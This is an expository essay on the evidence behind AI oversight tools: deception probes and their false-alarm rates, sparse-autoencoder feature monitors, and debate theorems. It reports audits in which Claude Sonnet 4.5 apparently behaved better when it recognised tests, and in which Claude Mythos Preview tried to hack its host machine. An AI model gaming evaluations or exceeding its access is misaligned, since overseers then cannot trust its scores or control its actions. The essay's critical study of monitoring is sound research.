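Whether an alarm counts as false depends on the definition of a lie. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as lying when it contradicts what it would say in its ordinary role as an assistant, even if it is playing a character who believes the falsehood. The researchers chose this definition because users read the same false content whatever the model's reason for producing it. A good lie detector should therefore fire when a model playing their medieval physician gets the facts wrong, whereas firing on the medieval peasant in the other study is a mistake. Both definitions are defensible, but a writer who cites a probe's accuracy at "detecting lies" has to say which one the researchers used.

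Earlier probes also did badly under this second definition. Von Klinski and colleagues collected 8,916 responses from three open models, which answered each question once as an assistant and once as one of 15 characters, including a flat-earther and an astrologer. Many of the eight existing probes they tested failed, especially when the researchers put the true and the false answer under the same character's instructions, so that the instructions no longer indicated which answer was true.

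The researchers built three datasets to find out what the probes had learned. Each sets truth against something that normally accompanies it. In one, the model must add 7 and 6 and put its answer in square brackets. The probe then scores "(13)", which is correct but breaks the formatting rule, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. A probe that rates "[11]" as more truthful has learned to detect obedience to the formatting rule. The second dataset separates truth from how probable the answer is, and the third separates it from what the character privately believes.

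Every earlier probe failed at least one of the three tests. A new probe, trained on elementary facts and on answers that conflict with instructions, passed all three. This is encouraging for anyone designing a monitor, but the same team built the probe and the tests, and an untested confounder could still cause errors.

### False alarms at the scale of deployment

Researchers often summarise a detector's performance with its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive case scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC doesn't account for how rare deception is or measure how the detector performs at any particular alarm threshold.

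In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour by AI agents under pressure, a probe for falsified claims reached an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set so that 2% of neutral turns raised an alarm, the probe caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification. At 1%, it caught 18.9%. When the target also included concealment and evasive answers, detection at the 2% setting fell to 35.9%.

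The false alarm rate applies to single turns, and an agent may take dozens of turns in one task. If the turns are independent, a 2% rate gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm over 50 neutral turns (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). The agent was Google's Gemini, but the researchers replayed its transcripts through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied the probe to that model's activations. Their result supports a tool for screening transcripts, and it would be wrong to cite it as proof that researchers can see deception inside Gemini.

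When deceptive answers are rare, a monitor can flag far more honest answers than deceptive ones. In a hypothetical case, a model gives a million answers a day, 100 of them deceptive, and its monitor catches 95% of the deceptive answers and flags 1% of the honest ones. Each day it would flag 95 deceptive answers and about 10,000 honest ones.

| | Deceptive | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
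| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |

Fewer than 1% of the flagged answers are deceptive (95 out of 10,094). If a reviewer needs two minutes for each, the company has to pay for about 336 hours of reviewing every day. In general, if *b* is the share of answers that are deceptive, *s* the share of those that the monitor catches, and *f* its false alarm rate on honest answers, then

share of alarms that are real = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

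For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate *f* would have to fall to about 0.01%, a hundred times lower, with no loss of detection. The *AgentDecept* probe lost two-thirds of its detections when its false alarm rate only halved. The mix of traffic also matters. If 1% of the honest answers were fiction or sarcasm, and the monitor flagged 90% of those, daily false alarms would rise from about 10,000 to nearly 19,000.

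The plan could still work. A flagged answer in the example is 94 times as likely to be deceptive as an average one, so the company could pass flagged answers to a slower, more expensive check before any human saw them. The plan's safety would then depend on that second check and on how often both checks miss the same deceptive answers.

### What Anthropic claimed for its features

Developers could build another kind of monitor with a sparse autoencoder, by finding the dictionary entries that stand for deception or dangerous knowledge and watching for them to activate. Much of the hope for this approach comes from two papers by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

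In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues studied a language model with a single layer and 512 internal units, and found features that were easier to interpret than the units. They also listed what a good dictionary of features would let people do, including "Monitor the network for the activation of a specific feature". They made this conditional on researchers being able to interpret both what activates each feature and what it does, and on the features accounting for a significant part of the layer's work. They took no position on whether models are really made of features or whether features are only a convenient description.

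The researchers had some evidence that features transfer between models. When they trained a second model from a different random start, the typical feature in the first model had a counterpart in the second whose activity correlated with it at 0.72, compared with 0.46 for single neurons. But the two models shared a design and training data, and the researchers called this the most minimal version of universality one could hope for.

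In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with dictionaries of up to 34 million features. They found features for deception, power-seeking, flattery and security flaws in code, and showed that adjusting them could change the model's behaviour. When they forced the security-flaw feature to five times its highest observed value, Claude wrote a program with a memory bug. In another test, they asked Claude to forget a word, and it said it had. When they turned up a feature for honesty, it answered accurately instead.

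"Scaling Monosemanticity" states that the work "does not show that any features are *actually* useful for safety", only that many seem plausibly useful. It distinguishes between knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying, and notes that a feature for dangerous AI could activate while a model explains that it is harmless.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" has other caveats that apply to most of the premises a monitor would need. It says that the features found were probably orders of magnitude short of the full set, even in the one layer studied, and that the analysis would have to hold on unfamiliar inputs before it could give any confidence. It does report two encouraging signs: features learned from text also responded to images, and features often responded both to abstract discussion of a concept and to concrete examples of it. It lists as an open question what features do when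 a developer trains a model to misbehave in secret.

A feature's name can also overstate what the feature detects. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* warns that naming features after the examples that activate them most strongly gives "a false sense of security". It argues that most of the text that activates the Golden Gate Bridge feature has nothing to do with the bridge. A monitor named "deception" could likewise respond mostly to text unrelated to deception.

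A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct data accurately without finding most of its features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes tests on artificial data whose true features the researchers knew. Three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, although they explained about 71% of the variation in the data. Anthropic's autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variation in the model's activations. Real activations may behave differently from artificial data, so nobody should conclude that Anthropic found 7–9% of Claude's features. But nobody can infer from a figure like 65% that the autoencoder has found a particular dangerous concept.

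### Google DeepMind's practical test

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported an attempt to use sparse autoencoders for a practical task. They wanted one that anyone could describe without mentioning interpretability, so they chose detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts disguised by jailbreaks. They held back some datasets and jailbreaks for a final test. They expected a probe built on a few readable features to do well on this unfamiliar material because it would have less room to pick up accidental patterns.

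An ordinary linear probe on the raw activations of Google's Gemma 2 model was almost perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. A probe that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. One with about 20 features fitted them and worked on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. An ordinary probe also did worse when given the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations, which suggests that the reconstruction had lost relevant information.

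Anthropic's comparison had instead favored features over probes. Templeton and colleagues built simple probes from a handful of examples and mostly couldn't interpret them or steer the model with them, though they could do both with features. The two results are compatible, since DeepMind had 4,046 training examples and features may still be the better choice when examples are scarce. Templeton and colleagues had also said it remained to be seen whether the advantage of features would matter in practice.

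Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) likewise found, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, that simple methods could match autoencoders at spotting poor-quality data and misleading correlations. They noted that earlier successes each examined a single example in detail and used comparison methods of varying quality. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, an informal account of the project, they say they were "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared once they found a strong alternative to compare with. A paper that reports a safety use for features without such a comparison may show only that the task was easy.

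Smith and colleagues lowered the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders and speculated that the field had invested too much in them, but wrote that they didn't think the method was useless. The model might not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case the autoencoder was working as intended. The claim that "DeepMind showed that sparse autoencoders don't work" therefore makes their result sound more negative than it was.

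Later in 2025, team member Nanda and colleagues made a general case for judging interpretability methods by their results on stand-in tasks. They called this approach pragmatic interpretability and advised researchers to try simple methods first.

When a finding is already about a task, the step from finding to design is shorter, but some of the gap remains. A probe that recognises harmful requests from users is good evidence for a filter on those requests, but weak evidence for a monitor that catches the model's own deception. Researchers can also get better at the stand-in task without getting closer to the goal, so Nanda and colleagues advise them to keep looking for flaws in their own tasks.

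### Designs that assume superposition

The case for sparse autoencoders rests partly on a theory called superposition. According to this theory, a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own combination of units, so a single unit appears to respond to unrelated things. If that is right, researchers can't interpret a network by reading single units and need a dictionary of the combinations. Templeton and colleagues found the theory useful but wrote that it "still isn't that tested", a caveat that writers who propose monitors seldom repeat.

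In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that most individual units are understandable after all, estimating that about 90% of the units in one open language model have a single main job if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Anthropic researchers reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) that a unit rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time.

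These findings weaken the case for any design justified by the claim that single units are uninterpretable, but they don't refute superposition. A concept can be spread over many units even if each unit has one main function, and a unit that never represents two concepts at once may still represent them on different occasions. It would also be hasty to propose a monitor that reads units directly and cite the 90% as its likely coverage. That figure describes one model, and it doesn't show whether the concepts that matter for safety are among the remaining 10%.

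### Citing passages beside their sources

Scott Alexander's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a 2023 essay for general readers, introduced many people to Anthropic's first paper. Alexander reports the model's size correctly and quotes the researchers at length on the difficulty of scaling up, including their warning that the autoencoder could cost more to train than the model it explains. He then imagines a complete map of a large model's features, which another AI would search for signs that the model relies on racial stereotypes or plans to kill everyone. "This probably works for racial stereotypes," he writes, but he thinks a murder plot would be harder to detect because the AI doing the searching might lie.

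Bricken and colleagues ran no experiment on stereotypes or on any model that judges people. They found features for such things as Arabic script, the word "the" in mathematical text, and the word "God". The evidence for the automated search was also thin. A few paragraphs earlier, Alexander describes OpenAI's attempt to have GPT-4 explain the units of GPT-2 as a mixture of intriguing results and "random gibberish". He hedges with "probably", but readers can't tell from that word that coverage, transfer and accuracy are all uncertain.

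*Unveiling the Mind of Claude 3 Sonnet*, a United Nations University blog post about the second paper, concludes that by understanding why features activate, developers can work towards systems "aligned with ethical standards and safety protocols", and that the research is "paving the way for more responsible and trustworthy AI technologies". Templeton and colleagues share this hope, but they presented it as a long-term aspiration and said in the next paragraph that they hadn't shown any feature to be useful for safety. The post describes the research as already moving towards that goal.

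Developers also stretch their own results. Anthropic's announcement of *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) says the findings provide "a path to breaking down complex neural networks into parts we can understand", though it acknowledges that the networks studied were small. The paper lists whether the method would work on large models among the most important open questions, and the researchers were hopeful but didn't know. Eight months later they reported that it had extended to Claude 3 Sonnet, which partly justified their optimism about scale, but breaking complex networks down into parts we can understand is still a goal.

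The DeepMind report cites Kantamneni and colleagues accurately, even though the citation weakens the team's one positive result. Autoencoders had helped the team find misleading patterns in their own data, such as differences in formatting between harmful and harmless prompts. Smith and colleagues added that they could plausibly have found these patterns without autoencoders, and cited Kantamneni and colleagues for showing that simpler methods could be similarly effective. Kantamneni and colleagues say almost exactly that in their abstract, about the same use of autoencoders.

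### What imperfect tools have done in real audits

People who work with these tools can fairly object to the standard applied so far, since no safety method is guaranteed to work and a tool that sometimes gives wrong results can still uncover problems that nobody would otherwise have noticed. An auditor who treats an alarm as a lead and checks it by other means loses some time if the alarm is false. But when a monitor is the only safeguard, nothing else is in place to catch the problems it misses.

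There is evidence that this works. In one small example, DeepMind found and removed formatting differences that its ordinary probes might otherwise have learned to recognise, making them look better than they were.

Nanda and colleagues give a larger example, from Anthropic's 2025 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had shown no misaligned behaviour in a set of tests, and the auditors suspected that it recognised them as tests. They found a direction in its activations associated with being evaluated and subtracted it while the model ran, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. The auditors could learn that the perfect score was unreliable without a complete theory of how the model represents evaluation.

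The finding supports the claim that the clean result depended in part on something the auditors could manipulate, which was enough to matter for an audit. Citing the 8% as the model's true rate of misbehaviour would be a stretch, because the subtraction may have removed only part of the model's awareness or disturbed something else. The finding also doesn't support a design in which developers suppress that awareness and then trust the score.

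Anthropic's safety report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, shows why such tools need testing in each new use. The model sometimes tried to hack the computer it was running on, and a sparse autoencoder showed that features for security risks and unsafe code were active when it did. When the auditors blocked those features, as a designer might have proposed, the model became more aggressive, apparently because it had been using them to recognise risky actions and hold back.

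## The debate theorem and what it shows about supervising AI

Developers can also supervise a model without looking inside it, by judging its work and training it on their verdicts. This fails when the work is too long or difficult for people to assess. Complexity theory seems to help, because some of its theorems describe a weak checker that gets reliable answers from a much stronger machine. The best known in AI safety is the debate theorem that Irving and colleagues published in 2018.

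### Checking and producing

A simpler argument for human oversight is that checking an answer is easier than producing one. If people can check a sudoku they could never solve, perhaps they can supervise an AI that is better than they are at programming or research. The widespread belief that P and NP are different classes gives the argument some authority. Irving and colleagues compare P to tasks a human can do, and NP to tasks a human can only judge, such as a backflip by an oddly built robot.

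By definition, solutions to problems in NP can be checked quickly, so a proof that P and NP differ would show only that some of these problems are hard to solve. It would not show that checking is easier than solving for a particular task, such as judging whether a research plan is safe, because theorems about NP don't establish whether that task is in NP.

The definition also requires quick checking only for "yes" answers. Suppose a team asks whether any input makes a network produce a harmful output. If the answer is "yes", a single such input proves it. If the answer is "no", as the team hopes, no known kind of short evidence would prove it for every network. Similarly, a code reviewer can quickly confirm a bug that someone points out, but can't quickly confirm that no bugs remain.

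An AI's answer, unlike a sudoku grid, may also be built to fool the person checking it, because training on human verdicts rewards whatever convinces the humans. Irving and colleagues note that AI agents had already learned to fool their reward functions. The argument is strongest where the check is a fixed rule. DeepMind's AlphaZero could reach superhuman strength at Go by playing against itself because the rules determine who has won, however obscure the moves.

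Irving and his co-authors designed debate for tasks that people can't check alone. If one AI's answer has a flaw too subtle for the human judge to notice, a second AI can point it out. That criticism may also be flawed, so the first AI can reply, and the exchange continues until the disagreement is simple enough for the judge to settle.

### The theorem and its proof

In the debate game, two AI agents, Alice and Bob, see a question and each state an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which agent said the most true and useful things, and that agent wins while the other loses.

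For the theorem, Irving and colleagues replace the human with an algorithm *H*, which reads the question *q* and the statements and outputs 1 if Alice wins or 0 if Bob wins. *H* must run in polynomial time, but the debaters can use unlimited computing power. Longer debates can settle harder questions. In the table, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every".

| Statements | The answer is "yes" when | Class |
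|---|---|---|
| None | *H*(*q*) = 1 | P |
| One by Alice | ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*) = 1 | NP |
| One by Alice, then one by Bob | ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1 | Σ₂P |
| Polynomially many, in turn | ∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1 | PSPACE |

The third row is like an argument about where to go on holiday. Alice wins if she can name a destination that the judge prefers to anything Bob names in reply.

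Theorem 1 of the paper concerns the last row. For any problem in PSPACE, we can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play in a debate of polynomial length gives the correct answer.

The proof takes two steps. The first is to write the PSPACE question in the form in the last row, which a textbook result shows is always possible for a suitable *H*. The second is to treat that formula as a game, with each ∃ as a move by Alice and each ∀ as a move by Bob. Alice can win whatever Bob says if the formula is true, and otherwise Bob can win whatever she says, so the winner under optimal play reveals the answer.

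The theorem is almost entirely a textbook result restated in terms of debate. It is therefore very secure, but nothing in its proof depends on how people judge arguments or how neural networks learn.

### A debate about prime numbers

Irving and his co-authors illustrate the theorem by counting primes. There are six primes up to 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Suppose Alice says there are seven. She must also give a count for each half of the range, and Bob then picks the half where he says her count is wrong.

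| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her counts for the two halves | True counts | Half that Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 9–12 |
| 9–12 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 9–10 |
| 9–10 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 9 |

After four halvings, Alice has to defend the claim that 9 is prime. The judge sees that 9 = 3 × 3 and awards the debate to Bob. Alice could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but her two counts must add up to the total she is defending, so at least one of them is always wrong. If she had said six and counted honestly, Bob would have had no false half to pick.

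The judge's work grows slowly as the numbers get larger. For numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰, which is about 10³⁰, the judge checks 100 additions and tests one number. The debaters have to know how many primes lie in each range, and the best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^(*n*/2) steps for numbers of *n* bits. That is about 10¹⁵ steps when *n* is 100, which a large computer could manage, but about 10¹⁵⁰ when *n* is 1,000, which no computer could. The theorem covers both cases because it places no limit on how much the debaters can compute.

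### What a real debate would lack

The theorem assumes optimal play, and developers can only train models to play well. Irving and colleagues knew of no theory explaining why training agents against each other should settle on optimal play. They describe a possible cycle in which both agents become honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to an agent that starts lying again.

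The judge in the theorem also never makes a mistake. The paper's one experiment shows what can happen when a judge does. Two debaters saw a handwritten digit and argued over which digit it was, taking turns to reveal single pixels to a judge, which was a small neural network. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels and 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose them, so the lying debater still won 11.1% of debates. The judge's errors with random pixels were fairly scattered, but the successful lies clustered on the digits 8 and 9, where the liar had found the judge was weak. Human judges have weaknesses too, such as a tendency to accept arguments for what they already believe.

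The theorem allows a different judge for each problem, and choosing a judge means writing exact rules that turn the question into a game. A company would instead ask the same few people to judge contracts, medical advice and computer code. It would also ask questions that have no formal answer, such as whether an AI will do what its users want. The number of primes up to 16 is the same whatever a judge thinks, but nobody has a mathematical definition of doing what users want, and writing one would be a large part of the alignment problem.

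Debate can work with people only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues call this their central claim and say that whether it holds in a particular setting is an empirical question. The theorem proves the claim only for perfect players and a perfect judge.

The paper's wording is not always this careful. Its introduction says that the theorem corresponds to "aligned agents exponentially smarter than the judge". In the theorem, only the players' computing time is exponential, which isn't the same as general intelligence. The players have no goals apart from winning, so nothing in the proof makes them aligned. The paper adds in the next sentence that whether debate works with humans is "more subtle", and it calls these arguments "analogies only" in the section with the proof.

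According to a later passage on judges who believe what they want to hear, the theorem indicates "some threshold of judge performance" above which only the debaters' abilities limit debate. But the theorem assumes a judge who makes no mistakes, so it can't show that such a threshold exists or where it would be. The paper's conclusion lists this assumption among the gaps in the theory. A later writer could accurately quote either the paper's bold sentences or its cautious ones.

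### Ranking proposals by complexity class

Alignment researchers have since applied the same test to other ways of training AI. They treat the human as a polynomial-time algorithm and assume that training produces a model that is optimal for the training objective. A training method reaches a complexity class if, for every problem in the class, the human has some strategy that makes the optimal model answer correctly.

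Imitation, in which a model copies a human, reaches only P. Debate reaches PSPACE, and so does a scheme in which AI assistants help people judge other AIs. A proposal modelled on prediction markets reaches EXP, the problems a computer can solve in exponential time. Debate with cross-examination, in which each debater can question separate copies of the other, reaches NEXP, the problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Some schemes reach every problem an algorithm can decide, if the judge can refer to objects of unlimited size without reading them in full.

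Researchers disagree about how literally to take these rankings. No person could multiply a trillion numbers, even though that problem is in P, so the human can't literally solve every problem in P. People can also solve small cases of problems that are probably outside P. Complexity classes describe how the time or memory a problem requires grows with its size, whereas a person has a fixed amount of time and patience. Critics add that if no physical machine can play the optimal strategies, a safety argument about those strategies doesn't cover any system people can build.

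Defenders answer that the proofs are analogies for how a scheme is meant to extend human judgement. This defence works better for some proofs than for others. The debate proof narrows a disagreement to one point, as a real debate is supposed to do. But some of the other proofs have the human simulate a computer one step at a time, which nobody expects to happen in practice.

The rankings are also lower bounds. One scheme, in which a person delegates parts of a question to copies of a model, moved from PSPACE to EXP when someone found a better proof, although the scheme hadn't changed. Citing a higher class as evidence that a proposal is safer would be a mistake.

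### Human judgement as a black box

An older theorem, IP = PSPACE (IP stands for interactive proof), looks even more useful for oversight. It needs only one AI, a powerful prover that can convince a polynomial-time verifier of the answer to any PSPACE problem. If the prover cheats, the verifier will almost certainly catch it.

The proof relies on turning logic into arithmetic. The verifier replaces "*x* and *y*" with *xy*, and "*x* or *y*" with 1 − (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*). When *x* and *y* are 0 or 1, the results match ordinary logic. But the formulas can also be evaluated at other numbers, such as *x* = 5. The verifier tests the prover at randomly chosen numbers, which makes it very hard for a cheating prover to stay consistent.

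This method fails if part of the question is "would a human reviewer accept this clause?" The reviewer can answer for a real clause, but there is no fact about what she would say if an input were 5. Complexity theorists call such a reviewer an oracle, a black box that answers questions without showing how. A theorem relativises if it stays true when everyone involved can consult the same oracle. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that IP = PSPACE becomes false when computations can use a black box. The debate theorem does relativise, because its proof only treats a formula as a game and does not depend on how the judge reaches an answer.

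Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, looked for single-prover methods that work despite this problem. Earlier work had shown that no such method can cover every computation, because an answer may depend on all of the oracle's replies, and the verifier would then have to check them all. The paper gives methods for narrower cases, including robust computations, whose result stays the same if a small fraction ε of the oracle's replies change. For these, the verifier can spot-check the replies, and in one of the paper's protocols the number of checks grows like 1/ε, however many replies the computation used.

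Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural assumption for human judgement. People make mistakes, so a conclusion that depends on every verdict has little value. They suggest asking several people and taking the majority answer. A majority vote would help with occasional slips, but not with a mistake that most people share.

The paper also drops caveats from one of its sources. It quotes a team at the UK's AI Security Institute as claiming that an interactive proof result "must relativize" to be relevant to AI safety. The team had presented this rule as a heuristic, limited it to settings where something like a human does the checking, and said someone might find an exception.

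### Flaws that neither debater can find

Bob won the debate about primes because he always knew which half contained the error. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes what happens when a debater doesn't know this. Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions, and fixed several problems, such as debaters who dodged questions or exploited ambiguous words. But a dishonest debater could still often build an argument that both debaters knew was wrong but in which neither could find the mistake.

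The simplest example uses a very large number that is the product of two unknown primes. Computers can quickly show that such a number is not prime, but they have no fast way to find its factors. Alice claims that the number has no factors below some number *X* and none above it. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but he can't tell which without information about the factors. If he guesses, Alice divides the range again. If one step in a million is false, random guesses find it in about one debate in a million.

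In this example the judge might notice that Alice's argument looks suspicious. Barnes and Christiano found the physics cases harder, because honest arguments could also be long and fail if any one step was wrong. They describe a general strategy in which the dishonest debater keeps adding relevant subclaims that are each about 50% likely to be true if the debater's answer is wrong. After ten of these, at least one is almost certainly false, but not even the debater knows which.

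The theorem remains true, because an unlimited Bob could factor the number, but the authors changed their view of its relevance. They had hoped that real debaters might represent problems cleverly enough to make up for limited computing power, and they now called this hope "overly optimistic". In the complexity analogy, if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, debate reaches only MA, a class similar to NP in which the checker can use random numbers. Most of debate's gain from NP to PSPACE had come from assuming that the debaters had unlimited computing power.

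Citing this work as proof that debate fails would also be a stretch. The experiments used people rather than trained AI debaters, and the researchers say they can't see a way to tell the two kinds of argument apart, which is weaker than proving that there isn't one. They still thought debate could verify some arguments too long for people to check unaided.

### What later protocols repair

In the doubly-efficient debate described by Brown-Cohen and colleagues in 2023, the honest debater no longer needs unlimited computing power. It needs only polynomial time, even if its opponent's computing power is unlimited. One debater writes out the whole argument and the other points to a faulty step, so a person has to judge only a fixed number of steps. For a legal contract, that could mean reading a few sentences, however long the contract is.

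The theorem requires that a debater be able to write out an argument that a careful human could have checked in full. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version humans can judge may be far too long for the AI to produce, even if the AI's own reasoning is short. The 2023 paper also models human inconsistency as random and independent from one question to the next. The authors checked their main theorem for this setting with the proof assistant Lean, which guards against mistakes in the derivation but can't show that people's errors are independent.

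*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses the hidden flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the false one and only estimates how likely each is to be false. Alice then picks a subclaim and earns a reward if she can say whether his estimate is too high or too low. If one of her ten subclaims is false and neither of them can tell which, Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false, so Alice can't reliably gain by challenging his estimates.

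An honest Alice can still lose if her argument is unstable. The theorem requires stability, which means that small errors in the subclaims have only a small effect on the conclusion. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to erase the majority, so the conclusion is fairly stable. A long mathematical proof is unstable because one false step can invalidate it. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, which makes it less useful but doesn't cause it to accept falsehoods.

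The method can require many debates and a lot of computing power. With ten subclaims per round, ten rounds and the degree of stability in the drug example, the number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal falls from about ten billion to about a million, ignoring constant factors. The bound on Bob's computing needs includes a factor of 2^(3*q*) for *q* subclaims, which is over a billion when *q* is ten. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but it constructs him with a procedure that needs the correct answers and that the authors say nobody can run in practice. Developers would have to hope that training finds him. The guarantee is also an average over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about any one of them.

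The word "avoiding" in the title is stronger than the abstract's claim that the protocol mitigates the problem under certain assumptions. A footnote in the July 2026 version says that the definition of stability caused an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, and that three newly added authors found and fixed the error. Anyone who relied on the first version needs to check which definition they used.

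*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) builds on this protocol and handles its limits well. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The sketch lists stability and good human input as assumptions, describes what happens if stability fails, and identifies the claims a developer would still have to defend.

### How later papers use the theorem

Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduce their prover-estimator protocol by saying that the 2018 paper proved that "a computationally limited human can accurately judge" much harder problems. The 2018 proof uses an error-free algorithm, chosen for each problem, as a stand-in for a person. The later paper's introduction drops the distinction between the algorithm and a person, even though Geoffrey Irving is an author of both papers. Its technical part restores the distinction by treating human judgement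 as an oracle.

The abstract of the 2023 paper similarly goes beyond its theorems when it says that the protocols can "verify the alignment of stochastic AI systems". The theorems show that the protocols can verify that a computation was carried out correctly, where the computation can include questions to a human. Checking the computation might also check alignment if a person could have judged every step and those judgements capture what people want, but the theorems don't establish either condition.

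The gap is wider in the next paper, *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026). Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues asked how much of a debate the judge has to read. They proved that for every problem debate can decide efficiently, the judge needs to read only a number of bits that grows like log *n*, where *n* is the size of the input. One debater writes out every step of the judge's computation, the other points to a step, and the judge checks only that step.

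They conclude that an input of a million bits needs "only around 20 queries", whatever the complexity of the problem. Twenty is the paper's lower bound for questions that depend on every bit of the input, since log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 19.9. The upper bound is still small, but it depends on the problem. It is log₂ *m* + 3, where *m* is the size of the circuit that does the judging, which gives 23 queries if *m* is a million, 43 if it is a million squared, and 63 if it is a million cubed.

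A query here is also a single bit, which is much less than a human judgement about a contract. The paper says the result gives "strong theoretical support" for debate as a practical way to supervise AI. But its list of open problems says that the debaters are unlimited, and that it is unknown whether the result holds when they aren't or whether debates between real language models behave this way. The theorem supports the narrower claim that in an ideal debate, the amount the judge has to read need not be an obstacle.

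Critics can overstate things too. In their abstract, Chen and colleagues at MIT say that debate assumes one of the two models is truthful. The 2018 paper instead let both agents say whatever they liked, in the hope that honesty would be the winning strategy. Chen and colleagues are more accurate in their introduction, where they explain that truthfulness depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute. Someone who read only the abstract would think that debate assumes the honesty it is meant to produce.

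Barnes and Christiano give the most faithful account of the theorem. They say that it concerns a polynomial-time judge, that it needed unlimited debaters, and that it "suggested" something about human oversight. They then explain why they no longer believe the suggestion. They state the theorem and these two assumptions in only two short paragraphs, so lack of space is not a good reason to leave the assumptions out.

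### The case for idealised proofs

Theorists can reply that an idealised result is a useful first test, even though nobody should expect a proof to cover real people and models. If a supervision scheme fails with perfect players and a perfect judge, adding human error is unlikely to fix it. Similarly, machine-learning researchers may trust an algorithm more if a convergence proof shows that a simplified version reaches the best solution, even though the version they run breaks the proof's assumptions.

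The history of debate research supports this view. Because the assumptions of the 2018 theorem were explicit, later researchers could ask what would happen if the debaters had limited time or the judge was a black box, and they designed new protocols for those cases. Irving has since joined an organisation called Resolution, which plans to continue this work. Reed writes in notes for a podcast episode that Resolution is not necessarily aiming for a complete proof of safety. A useful result might show that one family of algorithms works while another fails because of a particular obstacle, which would help companies decide where to put their effort.

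A scheme can work perfectly in the ideal case and still depend on debaters that nobody can train, so passing that test is weaker evidence than failing it. Failures also apply only under certain conditions. Single-prover proofs fail as a general method for computations that consult an oracle, but Chen, Kalai and Xi found versions that work when the computation is robust. A developer can cite the theorem as a reason to run debate experiments with human judges, but only those experiments can show how often the judges are right.

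## Impossibility proofs cited against alignment or advanced AI

Some pessimistic writers cite theorems from complexity theory about what no algorithm can do as proof that nobody can verify an AI, align it with human wishes, or build one that matches human abilities. Most of these theorems concern all programs at once, or the hardest cases of a problem, so they don't settle whether a particular system can be verified, aligned, or built.

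### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved a theorem about which properties of programs an algorithm can decide. It implies that if some computable functions count as safe and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether the function it computes is safe. The theorem covers only properties that depend on what a program does, so it doesn't apply to whether a program has more than 100 lines, which a computer can easily check.

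*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) reproduces the standard proof, which shows that a safety checker could be used to solve the halting problem. Suppose a checker could decide whether any given program ever reveals the user's password. Given any program *X* and any input *w*, we can write a new program that runs *X* on *w* and then, if that run ends, reveals the password. The new program is unsafe if *X* stops on *w* and safe if *X* runs forever, so we could use the checker to find out whether *X* stops. Turing proved that no algorithm can always do this, so the checker can't exist. The same construction works for any behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

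Every checker therefore fails on some program, either by giving a wrong answer or by never answering. But no single program defeats every checker, because either the checker that always answers "safe" or the one that always answers "unsafe" must be right about it. A lucky guess isn't a proof, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which Gumbau Mezquita also cites, implies that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic can't prove some true statements about programs. But neither theorem shows that a particular AI system is one of the hard cases.

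### What machine-checked proofs cover

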